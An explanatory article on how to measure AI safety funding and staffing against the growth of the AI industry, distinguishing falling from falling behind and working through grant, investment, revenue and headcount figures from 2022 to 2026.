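# Absolute and relative measures of AI safety resources during the AI boom

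## What is the difference between falling and falling behind?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, accidents or systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. Its resources are money, staff time, research output and public attention. All four have grown, but the AI industry has also grown very fast, which makes their progress hard to describe.

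AI safety resources fall when there are fewer dollars, people, papers or news articles than before. They fall behind when they shrink relative to AI as a whole. People often confuse the two, but resources can fall behind even in a year when safety has its largest budget ever.

In an exchange from March 2026, a columnist and OpenAI relied on different measures of safety staffing. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column published in Mint, reported a count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or roughly 3%. OpenAI objected that the estimate was too low and said that it had large and growing safety teams. That may well be so, but growing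 teams would rebut a claim that safety staff had fallen, and the columnist had complained that their share was small. The 3% figure couldn't show that safety was falling behind either, because it covers a single date and a trend needs at least two.

Low, falling and falling behind are easy to confuse in research too. In April 2024, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research* led with the finding that safety made up 2% of AI research. The figure came from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publishing. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* also reported that safety research grew 315% between 2017 and 2022. The field was small but growing fast, and Semafor's headline mentioned only its size.

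"The AI boom" here means the surge in AI investment, hiring, research and coverage that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026) reports estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that $145 billion went into AI infrastructure and model architectures in 2025 and that 2026 is on course for about $769 billion. The 2026 figure is a projection that doubles investment from the first half of the year, assuming the pace holds.

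Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus of similar strength. In AI, this would mean that each new jump in capability provokes a weaker safety response than the last. A drop in the amount of safety resources would be different evidence about habituation than a drop in their share of the total, which is one reason to distinguish the two.

### The growth-factor rule

An absolute measure is the amount itself. The estimate in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) that the field had 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025, against 400 in 2022, is an absolute measure of staff. (One FTE is the work of one full-time employee.) A relative measure divides the amount by something else, the denominator. Write S for safety resources in a given year and A for the denominator, say all AI investment. The relative measure is then

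s = S / A

Now let both quantities grow for a year, S at the rate g_S and A at the rate g_A. Eurostat's *Percentage change* (2021) has the standard formula for such a rate: divide the later number by the earlier one, subtract 1, and multiply by 100 to get a percentage. Leave out the last two steps and what remains is the growth factor, 1 + g. A quantity that doubles has a growth factor of 2, and safety research that grew 315% has one of 4.15 (not 3.15, which is an easy slip). The new relative measure is

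s_new = S(1 + g_S) / A(1 + g_A) = s × (1 + g_S) / (1 + g_A)

The relative measure is multiplied by g_S / g_A, where g_S is the growth factor of safety resources and g_A is the growth factor of the denominator. It falls whenever g_S is smaller than g_A, so it can fall even when safety resources are growing quickly.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that safety spending rises from $100 million to $150 million while AI investment rises from $50 billion to $100 billion. Safety spending has grown by 50%, but its ratio to AI investment has fallen by a quarter, from 0.20% to 0.15%. One commentator could correctly report the increase and another the decline.

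There are two ways to get the size of that drop wrong. The first is to confuse percentages with percentage points. The ratio fell by only 0.05 percentage points, but that is 25% of its starting value. The second is to subtract one growth rate from the other, which here gives 50 − 100 = −50%, twice the true fall. Subtraction is a tolerable approximation when both rates are a few per cent, but the rates in a boom are far too large for it.

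Small differences in growth rates also compound. If safety spending grows 40% a year and AI investment 60%, the ratio of safety spending to AI investment changes by a factor of 1.4 / 1.6 = 0.875 each year. After five years, safety spending has grown more than fivefold, but the ratio has nearly halved. At the pace McKinsey projects for 2026, the denominator would grow by a factor of about 5.3 in a year, so safety spending would have to rise about 430% that year to keep the ratio constant.

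The table shows what can happen when safety spending and AI investment both change. Every row starts with $100 million of safety spending and $50 billion of AI investment, a ratio of 0.20%.

| What happens | Safety spending after | AI investment after | Ratio after | Did safety fall? | Did it fall behind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI grows, safety grows faster | $250 million | $100 billion | 0.25% | No | No |
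| AI grows, safety grows more slowly | $150 million | $100 billion | 0.15% | No | Yes |
| AI grows, safety shrinks | $80 million | $100 billion | 0.08% | Yes | Yes |
| AI shrinks, safety grows | $120 million | $25 billion | 0.48% | No | No |
| AI shrinks, safety shrinks more slowly | $80 million | $25 billion | 0.32% | Yes | No |
| AI shrinks, safety shrinks faster | $40 million | $25 billion | 0.16% | Yes | Yes |

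When AI investment is growing, any fall in safety spending also lowers its ratio to that investment, because a smaller number is being divided by a larger one. But the ratio can fall without a fall in safety spending, as the second row shows, so evidence that safety fell behind doesn't establish that it fell. If the ratio rises while AI investment grows, safety spending must have grown faster than AI investment.

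All of this depends on the boom continuing. In the fifth row, funders cut safety spending by a fifth, but the ratio still rises because AI investment has halved. If the ratio rose after a crash in AI investment, that would be poor evidence of new concern about safety.

### Shares, ratios and gaps

Relative measures are either shares or ratios. In a share, the numerator is part of the denominator, as with safety staff among all staff or safety papers among all AI papers. Epidemiologists call this a proportion, which *A Dictionary of Epidemiology* (1988, reproduced by the University of Pittsburgh) defines as a ratio of a part to the whole. Below, "ratio" refers only to the other form, in which the two quantities are separate. Philanthropic grants for safety compared with spending on data centres form a ratio, because no grant is part of a data-centre budget.

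The growth-factor rule works for both shares and ratios. A share can't exceed 100%, and when safety's share rises, the share of everything else must fall. Ratios have no upper limit, and neither quantity has to fall for the other to rise. The two measures are nearly equal when safety is a small part of the total. If we take the workforce in the Glass.ai count as 11,000, safety staff made up 3.4% of all employees, and their ratio to other employees was 3.5%.

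The absolute gap is found by subtracting one amount from another, whereas a share or ratio is found by dividing. The economist Finn Tarp, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Global income inequality down in relative terms, up in absolute sums* (2016), gave the example of two people in Vietnam who earn $1 and $10 a day in 1986. After thirty years of growth, they earn $8 and $80. The richer one still earns ten times as much, but the gap has grown from $9 to $72. Tarp and his colleagues found a sharper contrast worldwide, with income inequality falling on a relative measure between 1975 and 2010 but rising steeply on an absolute one.

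(There is a trap in the vocabulary. Researchers on inequality call the gap itself an "absolute" measure. Here "absolute measure" means the amount of safety resources, and the difference between two amounts is always "the gap".)

A gap can widen while a share or ratio rises, and for AI safety it nearly always will. The gap A − S widens whenever AI adds more dollars than safety does, which means g_A × A is larger than g_S × S, or equivalently, g_S is below g_A / s. The relative measure rises whenever g_S exceeds g_A. Between those two thresholds, safety grows at a faster rate than AI, but the dollar gap still widens. With s at 0.20%, the upper threshold is 500 times the lower one, so this range is wide. In the first row of the table, which falls within it, the ratio rises from 0.20% to 0.25% while the gap grows from $49.9 billion to $99.75 billion.

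AI publishing is a real example. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, computer vision research grew 121% between 2017 and 2022, while safety research grew 315%. By the growth-factor rule, the number of safety papers per computer vision paper rose by a factor of 4.15 / 2.21, or nearly 1.9. But ETO counted about 400,000 vision papers and about 30,000 safety papers over those six years. If 2022 was the busiest year for vision, annual vision output must have risen by at least 36,000 papers, more than the safety total for all six years, so the gap in annual output widened.

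Public-health researchers have argued for decades over whether to report the gap or the ratio. In *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to measuring unequal access to maternal and child health care, Barros and Victora (2013) work through a case in which a health service reaches 40% of the rich and 20% of the poor, and coverage of the rich then rises to 80%. The ratio stays the same if coverage of the poor rises to 40%, and the gap stays the same if it rises to 60%. Anywhere in between, the ratio falls while the gap widens. They regard the results as complementary and recommend publishing at least one measure of each kind. They argue that the ratio gives an idea of how unfair the situation is, and that the gap gives an idea of how much work it would take to close it.

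The second half of that argument doesn't apply well to AI safety. Closing the gap is a sensible goal for vaccination because everyone ought to be covered, but hardly anyone thinks the world should spend as much on AI safety as on all of AI. And as long as safety spending is a fraction of one per cent of AI investment, the gap nearly equals AI investment, so we can learn almost nothing about safety from it. Reporting two measures is still good advice, but for AI safety the useful pair is the amount and the share (or ratio).

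Reporting only the absolute or only the relative measure can change what readers conclude. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, showed 40 students at McGill University graphs of death rates in two invented populations before and after a health programme. In some scenarios, the gap between the populations shrank while the ratio grew. When students saw only the death rates in these scenarios, about a third of their answers were that inequality had increased. The experimenters then added a graph to the same death rates, showing some participants the ratio and others the gap. The proportion rose to 70% among those who saw the ratio and was 25% among those who saw the gap. Where the gap and ratio moved in the same direction, the extra graph made no detectable difference. This was a small experiment on students and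 fictional diseases, so the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight, but the effect is relevant here because absolute and relative measures of safety resources are liable to disagree during a boom.

### Why growth from a small base looks fast

A growth rate is a relative measure because it divides the change by the starting amount. Ten more papers a year is a 100% increase for a field that published ten and a 1% increase for one that published a thousand. Young fields, and countries that entered them recently, therefore tend to have high growth rates. In the country table of ETO's *AI safety*, India's output of safety papers grew 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, while that of the United States grew 66%. Over the same years, organisations in the United States contributed to 11,829 papers and organisations in India to 2,327. Growth rates are therefore a bad guide to which countries do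 the most safety research.

The same effect explains how ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a later update, could report that safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023 but made up only about 2% of all AI research. The original study also put the share at 2%, but the share may have changed between the two, because a figure rounded to 2% could be anywhere from 1.5% to just under 2.5%. A rise from one end of that range to the other would be an increase of about two-thirds.

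When spending rises by the same amount each year, its percentage growth falls because the base gets bigger. If funders start at $100 million and add $50 million every year, safety spending grows 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. On a chart of growth rates, that looks like funders are losing interest, even though they added the same sum each year.

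## Did safety funding fall, or only fall behind AI investment?

Funders promised about twice as much money for AI safety in 2025 as in 2024, and they expect to promise roughly three times the 2025 amount in 2026. A few funders shrank, and philanthropic giving may have dipped between 2022 and 2023, but the total is now far above its level at the start of the boom. Safety funding grew more slowly than AI investment on some measures and faster on others.

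### How much funders give

Most private money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy and funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These sums cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations), but exclude biosecurity grants.

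A commitment is money a funder has promised to give, perhaps over several years. The 2026 figure is also a forecast, but the increase doesn't depend much on the forecast coming true. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, as much as it did in all of 2025.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best compilation for the other funders. It covers thirteen of them, including Manifund itself, a platform for public grant proposals. Its columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, a 3.3-fold increase. Many of the entries are guesses, and the 2026 figures vary widely in quality.

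| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a web page since removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit covering all its causes |
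| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | No figure | $100 million | A target, with over $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round | $0 | $45 million | Its own forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Private communication with Manifund |
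| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million | Mixed |

Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own $351 million because Manifund includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient's figure lowers the 2025 total to about $508 million. But Coefficient's forecast for 2026 is larger than the 2025 total for all thirteen funders by either count, so the total would rise even if the other twelve gave nothing.

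The OpenAI Foundation's safety funding is the hardest to measure. In June 2026, the Foundation announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers the safety of AI models but also biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people. Manifund's figure of $250 million includes further grants the Foundation planned to add. By 1 November, the Foundation still hadn't published a list of the grants it announced in June. Manifund also cites figures from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy that cover all the Foundation's programmes, including research on curing diseases. By late September, the Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments and approved over $750 million in grant agreements, but had disbursed nearly $200 million. Its giving in 2026 is therefore about four times as large when measured by commitments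 as by disbursements, and AI safety's share of these totals isn't public.

### Was there a fall in 2022–2023?

If total safety funding fell during the boom, it most likely fell in the first year. The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started making grants in February 2022 and shut down that November, when FTX went bankrupt. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally of grant databases that he updated in January 2025, estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022.

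McAleese attributes about $80 million in 2023 to three funders: about $46 million to Open Philanthropy, $30 million to SFF and $4.3 million to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects. For the total to hold steady without the Future Fund, these three would have had to give $32 million more in 2023 than in 2022, an increase of about two-thirds. They may not have done so, and philanthropic funding quite possibly fell. The fall would have been smaller than these figures suggest if, as McAleese warns, some of the Future Fund's grants never reached their recipients in full.

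His 2023 figures for these three funders leave out several new sources of funding that year. The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April. A group of AI companies announced a $10 million safety fund in October, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants in December. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) provided another $10 million for the year, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. If these announcements count, total safety funding probably rose in 2023 even if philanthropic funding fell.

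AI investment fell in 2023 too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $253 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023, a drop of 21%. Private investment, one component of this, fell by only 8%, from $113 billion to $104 billion. If safety philanthropy fell by 10% that year, its ratio to corporate investment rose by 13%, but its ratio to private investment fell by 3%. Whether safety funding gained or lost ground would then depend on whether the measure of AI investment included mergers and share offerings.

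The table shows the figures that cover more than one year. A dash means no comparable figure is available. The 2026 figures are as of 1 November.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, its own figures | – | – | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion (forecast) |
| Coefficient, McAleese's count | – | $46 million | $63.6 million | – | – |
| SFF, its own figures | – | $33 million | $41 million | $35 million | $64 million |
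| LTFF | $5–6 million | $5–6 million | $5–6 million | $1.2 million | $0.7 million, then closed |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

### Funders that shrank while the total grew

SFF has long distributed the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and most of its grants go to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It gave 15% less in 2025 than in 2024, which, taken alone, would have suggested that donors were losing interest in the field. In 2026, its giving rose by 83% because Moskovitz, the main donor to Coefficient, joined the main round as a second funder and put in $29 million. Tallinn's part was $34 million, almost exactly what SFF recommended in all of 2025, so the rise doesn't show that his own interest recovered.

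The LTFF's grantmaking fell much further. In 2025 it gave $1.2 million across 20 grants, down from $5–6 million and 100–200 grants a year in previous years. It closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly attributed the closure to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy, which is a different problem from a lack of donors or a loss of concern about AI. The organisation that ran it opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which Manifund expects to give about $4 million in 2026.

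Between 2024 and 2025, combined annual funding from SFF and the LTFF fell by about $10 million, while Coefficient's commitments grew by $183 million. Total funding therefore rose, but a person who needed $30,000 for a few months of independent research was worse off, since Coefficient mostly seeks out its own grantees. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, has since partly filled this gap. By 1 November 2026, it had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year.

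Total safety funding depends heavily on Coefficient. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of it in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026, not counting what Moskovitz gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient changed its priorities, the total could fall even if every other donor gave more.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests powerful AI models before their release, is one of the largest public funders of safety work. In a plan for research budgets, DSIT (2025), the British science and technology ministry, allocated AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. This was a planned cut of 9% before inflation, and DSIT described the lower amount as enough to maintain current operations. At recent exchange rates, £66 million is more than any private funder in Manifund's table except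 Coefficient gave in 2025.

A year later, in October 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that AISI would receive an additional £120 million, but did not say over which years. If the money is spread equally over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, AISI's budget will be £100 million a year. If it covers a longer period, the annual increase will be smaller. Either way, the budget is now set to rise instead of fall, so a chart based on the 2025 plan would show the wrong direction.

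How much Britain spends on safety also depends on how safety is defined. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, lists the £120 million as part of more than £415 million for "AI security". The rest goes to a biosecurity initiative, a national cyber defence scheme and a centre for finding software vulnerabilities. All of these could reduce harm from AI, but researchers who study how to control AI systems would receive little of that money.

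American public funding is harder to add up. NSF planned to spend $20 million on a safety research programme over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The totals here understate public funding because they leave out the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart to AISI. Stanford HAI puts federal contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, but that figure covers all AI work, and none of it can be counted as safety funding without a separate tally of the safety work.

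### Why counts of the same year disagree

McAleese put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2024 at $63.6 million. Coefficient now reports $168 million for the same organisation and year, 2.6 times as much. Scope probably explains part of the difference, because Coefficient includes security and fieldbuilding, and McAleese may have classed fewer grants as safety. He also worked from the public grants database soon after the year ended, and Coefficient adds some grants to it late and leaves others out. The published figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

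McAleese's total for 2024 is $111 million across all the funders he counted, which is less than Coefficient alone reports. He also found about $20 million in SFF grants for 2024 and classed $13 million of it as AI safety, while SFF's own chart shows $41 million.

The disagreement is large enough that mixing the two sources creates false trends. On McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy's safety grants grew by 38% between 2023 and 2024. Combining his $46 million for 2023 with Coefficient's $168 million for 2024 would give growth of 265%. Combining his $63.6 million for 2024 with Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 would give 5.5-fold growth in a year, when Coefficient's own figures give 2.1-fold. A series can get the level wrong and still show the trend fairly well, but only if the error stays about the same from year to year.

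Unlisted grants can even make growth look like a fall. On 1 November 2026, Coefficient's database listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million from its main AI fund in 2025, and 75 grants worth $240.6 million so far in 2026. The 2026 total is 26% lower, or 11% lower if the ten months are scaled up to twelve. But the database omits at least three large grants that Coefficient has announced: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million for Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Adding these brings the 2026 total to at least $480 million, 48% above the listed total for 2025.

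The timing of payments causes a different problem. Redwood's grant covers two years, and Coefficient has also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Coefficient counts grants like these in full when it commits the money, though the recipients will spend it later. Suppose, as a simplification, that it pays every commitment in three equal yearly parts, starting in the year of the commitment, and that it commits exactly $1 billion in 2026. Payments in 2026 from the commitments of 2024 to 2026 would be

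(168 + 351 + 1,000) / 3 = $506 million

or about half the headline figure. If commitments then fell by 20% in 2027, to $800 million, payments would still rise to (351 + 1,000 + 800) / 3 = $717 million. A fall in new promises would coincide with a 42% rise in the money reaching researchers. Commitments are the better sign of what funders currently want to do, and payments are the better measure of what safety organisations can currently afford.

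Announcements are weaker evidence than either. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but according to Manifund the money seems never to have arrived. In 2021, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute did receive a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, which McAleese leaves out of his chart. That donation alone exceeds Manifund's total for 2025, so if he had counted it as safety funding for 2021, funding would appear to have stayed below its 2021 level in every year of the boom until 2026.

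Double counting has the opposite effect but matters less. Funders give to one another, so the same dollar can appear once when Coefficient grants it to BlueDot and again when BlueDot grants it to a researcher. McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF for this reason. Manifund leaves such overlaps in and argues that they don't change the overall picture. That seems right, because even if all the money from BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and Manifund were double-counted, removing it would lower the 2026 total by only $64 million, or about 3.5%.

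AI companies' own spending on safety is a much larger unknown. McAleese estimated it for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture by guessing the size of each safety team and multiplying by the cost of an employee. He assumed that cost was about twice the salary, to cover benefits, offices and some computing. His estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

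The same method gives a much larger estimate now. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four companies, who would cost about $224 million a year at $600,000 per person, his figure for OpenAI and Anthropic. This estimate is very rough because it applies an old cost to a count that OpenAI disputes, and safety researchers at these companies may use far more computing power than he allowed for. But it is about 40% of the total in Manifund's table for 2025, so a large rise or fall in company spending could occur without appearing in the philanthropic series.

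### What counts as AI investment?

Each commonly used denominator covers a different part of the AI industry. The narrowest is venture capital, the money that investors put into young private companies. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* finds that it fell from $257.3 billion in 2021 to $123.6 billion in 2023, then rose to $258.7 billion in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gets its data on deals from the firm Preqin. Its series omits the large sums that governments and public companies spend internally on AI. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related capital formation in the European Union reached as much as €294 billion in 2023, more than twice global AI venture capital that year.

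Stanford HAI uses data from another firm, Quid, and defines private investment more broadly, including private equity. It counts investment in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million, which came to $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025. Including mergers, minority stakes and public share offerings, corporate investment totaled $581.7 billion.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produces a third series, which also tracks investment in private AI companies. According to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), deals without a disclosed amount typically account for around 40% of the total, and CSET estimates their amounts from comparable deals. Our World in Data also adjusts the series for inflation, which neither the OECD nor most safety funders do. If someone divides unadjusted grants by adjusted investment,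 inflation raises the ratio slightly each year.

For AI investment in the United States in 2025, the OECD reports $194 billion and Stanford HAI reports $285.9 billion, 47% more. Coefficient's $351 million is equivalent to 0.18% of the OECD's figure and 0.12% of Stanford HAI's. Stanford HAI's broader definition can't fully explain the difference, because its figures would then be higher everywhere. For the United Kingdom, the OECD reports $13.8 billion and Stanford HAI only $5.9 billion, and the OECD's total for all countries outside the United States is also slightly higher. The databases must also differ in which companies they classify as AI companies, which deals they record, or which country they assign them to. Their figures for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, are hardly comparable, with the OECD counting $35.3 billion worldwide in 2025 and Stanford HAI counting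 $170.9 billion.

Between 2023 and 2025, AI investment grew by a factor of 2.1 in the OECD's series but 3.3 in Stanford HAI's. If safety funding had grown by a factor of 2.5 over those two years, it would have grown faster than AI investment in the OECD's series and slower than in Stanford HAI's.

The investment series leave out capital expenditure, or capex, which is what large technology companies spend on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. Much of this spending has nothing to do with frontier models, the usual subject of AI safety. Meta's servers, for example, also run Facebook and Instagram. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not what anyone invests in building it. Adding investment, capex and revenue together to get the size of the industry would count some dollars several times, because an investor's dollar can go to OpenAI, which spends it on renting computers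 from a cloud provider, which spends it on a data centre.

### The same funding, rising and falling

Coefficient's commitments grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, a factor of 351 / 168 = 2.09. Their ratio to any denominator therefore rose if the denominator grew by a smaller factor and fell if it grew by a larger one.

Meta reported capex of $39.2 billion in 2024 and $72.2 billion in 2025, a growth factor of 1.84. Coefficient's commitments grew by a factor of 2.09, so they rose 13% relative to Meta's capex, from $4.29 for every $1,000 Meta spent in 2024 to $4.86 in 2025.

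Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) that OpenAI's annualized revenue, which scales up a recent period's sales to a full year, grew from $6 billion to over $20 billion, a factor of at least 3.33. Coefficient's commitments grew by a factor of 2.09, so their ratio to OpenAI's revenue fell by at least 37% (2.09 / 3.33 = 0.63). For every $1,000 of OpenAI's revenue, Coefficient's commitments went from $28 to less than $18.

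The two private investment series from Stanford HAI also give a fall, though a smaller one.

| Denominator | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's capex | $39.2 billion | $72.2 billion | 1.84 | +13% |
| Private AI investment, world | $151.5 billion | $344.7 billion | 2.28 | −8% |
| Private AI investment, US | $109.9 billion | $285.9 billion | 2.60 | −20% |
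| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $6 billion | Over $20 billion | Over 3.3 | −37% or more |

The rise relative to Meta's capex depends on using Coefficient as a stand-in for all safety funding. Three other funders with figures for both years had a lower combined growth factor than Coefficient. SFF and the LTFF shrank. Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 amount, so it gave less than $30 million in 2024. Total funding from all four went from about $244 million to $447 million, a growth factor of 1.83. That is almost the same as Meta's, so the 13% rise disappears. The falls relative to the other denominators get larger.

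Almost every number for 2026 is provisional. Coefficient's forecast of over $1 billion implies that its commitments will grow by a factor of at least 2.85. Meta's capex isn't final, but Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, added up the four biggest spenders' plans after their first-quarter results and found a 77% increase from $410 billion in 2025. If the companies and Coefficient follow their plans, Coefficient's commitments will rise by about 61% relative to the four companies' capex.

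Whether Coefficient's commitments kept up with OpenAI's revenue in 2026 depends on which month's revenue figure is used. The Business Times reported in August 2026, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, that annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, about double its level at the end of 2025. At the end of September, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that it was close to $70 billion. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI didn't respond when Reuters asked about the figure. The ratio of Coefficient's commitments to OpenAI's revenue rises by about 42% in 2026 with the August figure but falls by about 19% with the September one.

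| Denominator | 2025 | 2026 | Kind of 2026 figure | Growth factor | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of four companies | $410 billion | $725 billion | Company plans | 1.77 | +61% |
| OpenAI's revenue, August report | Over $20 billion | Over $40 billion | Run rate | About 2 | About +42% |
| OpenAI's revenue, September report | Over $20 billion | Near $70 billion | Run rate, unnamed sources | About 3.5 | About −19% |
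| McKinsey's AI infrastructure estimate | $145 billion | $769 billion | Projection from half a year | 5.3 | −46% |

McKinsey's estimate and the four companies' capex both track AI infrastructure spending at least roughly, but one denominator grows three times as fast as the other. They can't measure the same spending, because McKinsey's total for 2025 is only about a third of the four companies' capex.

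Using Manifund's total for all thirteen funders instead of Coefficient's figure raises the growth factor of safety funding to 3.3. The relative fall then shrinks from 19% to about 7% when measured against the September revenue report, which is well within the error of such rough figures. It remains large, at 38%, when measured against McKinsey's projection.

From 2024 to 2026, safety funding falls behind OpenAI's revenue whichever revenue report is right. Coefficient's commitments grow about sixfold, from $168 million to $1 billion, while OpenAI's revenue grows by a factor of 6.7 on the August report and 11.7 on the September one. Relative to that revenue, the commitments fall by about a tenth on the August report and about half on the September one.

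## Did safety staff shrink, or did AI hiring grow faster?

The number of people working on AI safety grew by somewhere between 17% and 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. Anthropic's total workforce grew much faster. Safety staff may well have become a smaller share of companies like Anthropic, but outsiders can't check because the leading AI companies keep their safety headcounts private. OpenAI closed safety teams and lost several of their leaders, though many of those people went to other AI companies or took different jobs inside OpenAI.

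### Counting the field

McAleese, whose tally of grants appears above, also counted people in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. He searched for safety organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He also used data from MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. For each organisation, he checked the team page, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at its FTEs. For the big AI companies, he relied partly on their research agendas and publications.

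In 2022 he estimated 300 FTEs in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2025 he found 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and about 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. The largest employer on his lists is Britain's AISI, with 75 FTEs across both kinds of work. The European Union's AI Office has 50, and Anthropic has 40.

McAleese fitted a curve to the technical data and got growth of 21% a year since 2010. His two totals give a much higher rate of 40% a year, compounded over the three years in which the total rose from 400 to 1,100.

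Much of the difference comes from scope. Non-technical staff grew fivefold in those three years, or about 71% a year, while technical staff roughly doubled, or about 26% a year. The 21% figure covers technical staff only, and it averages over fifteen years, including a slow decade before 2020. (For non-technical staff McAleese reports growth of roughly 30% a year, but he fitted a straight line, on which percentage growth keeps falling, so 30% can only be some kind of average.)

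The rest of the difference comes from a change in the dataset. In 2022, McAleese assumed that each organisation began with one FTE and grew steadily to its present size. In 2025, he gave each organisation its current staff in every year since it started. DeepMind started in 2010, so its 30 safety researchers in 2025 account for 30 of the 50 FTEs he lists for 2010. This overstates staffing in the early years and makes growth look slower. One reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI that year, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

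Counting only the organisations on the 2025 lists that already existed in 2022 gives a revised 2022 total of 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs, far more than the original 2022 estimate.

| | 2022, as McAleese estimated it then | 2022, from his 2025 lists | 2025 | Annual growth from the old estimate | Annual growth within the 2025 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 386 | 604 | 26% | 16% |
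| Non-technical | 100 | 294 | 500 (489 itemised) | 71% | 18% |
| Total | 400 | 680 | 1,104 (1,093 itemised) | 40% | 17% |

The 40% figure is probably too high. Non-technical organisations that existed by 2022 now have nearly three times the staff he estimated for all non-technical work that year. Some of them surely grew, but he probably also found organisations in 2025 that he had missed before, and adding their existing staff to the count looks the same as growth.

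The 17% estimate is probably too low because it assumes that no organisation had a net gain in staff after 2022. It includes 40 safety researchers at Anthropic in 2022, but the company began 2023 with just 85 employees in total, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*.

Total safety staff is very unlikely to have fallen over these years. Organisations that started in 2023 or later had 438 FTEs by 2025, so the total could have fallen only if the older organisations had lost at least 40% of their staff.

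The growth curve flattens in 2025. Technical groups that started in 2023 have 136 FTEs on the list, those from 2024 have 83, and those from 2025 have 24. When a commenter asked whether growth was levelling off, McAleese replied that he had counted in September, before the year's remaining organisations existed. New groups are also small and hard to find, so lists like this usually show low numbers for the latest year.

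### Who is missing from the count?

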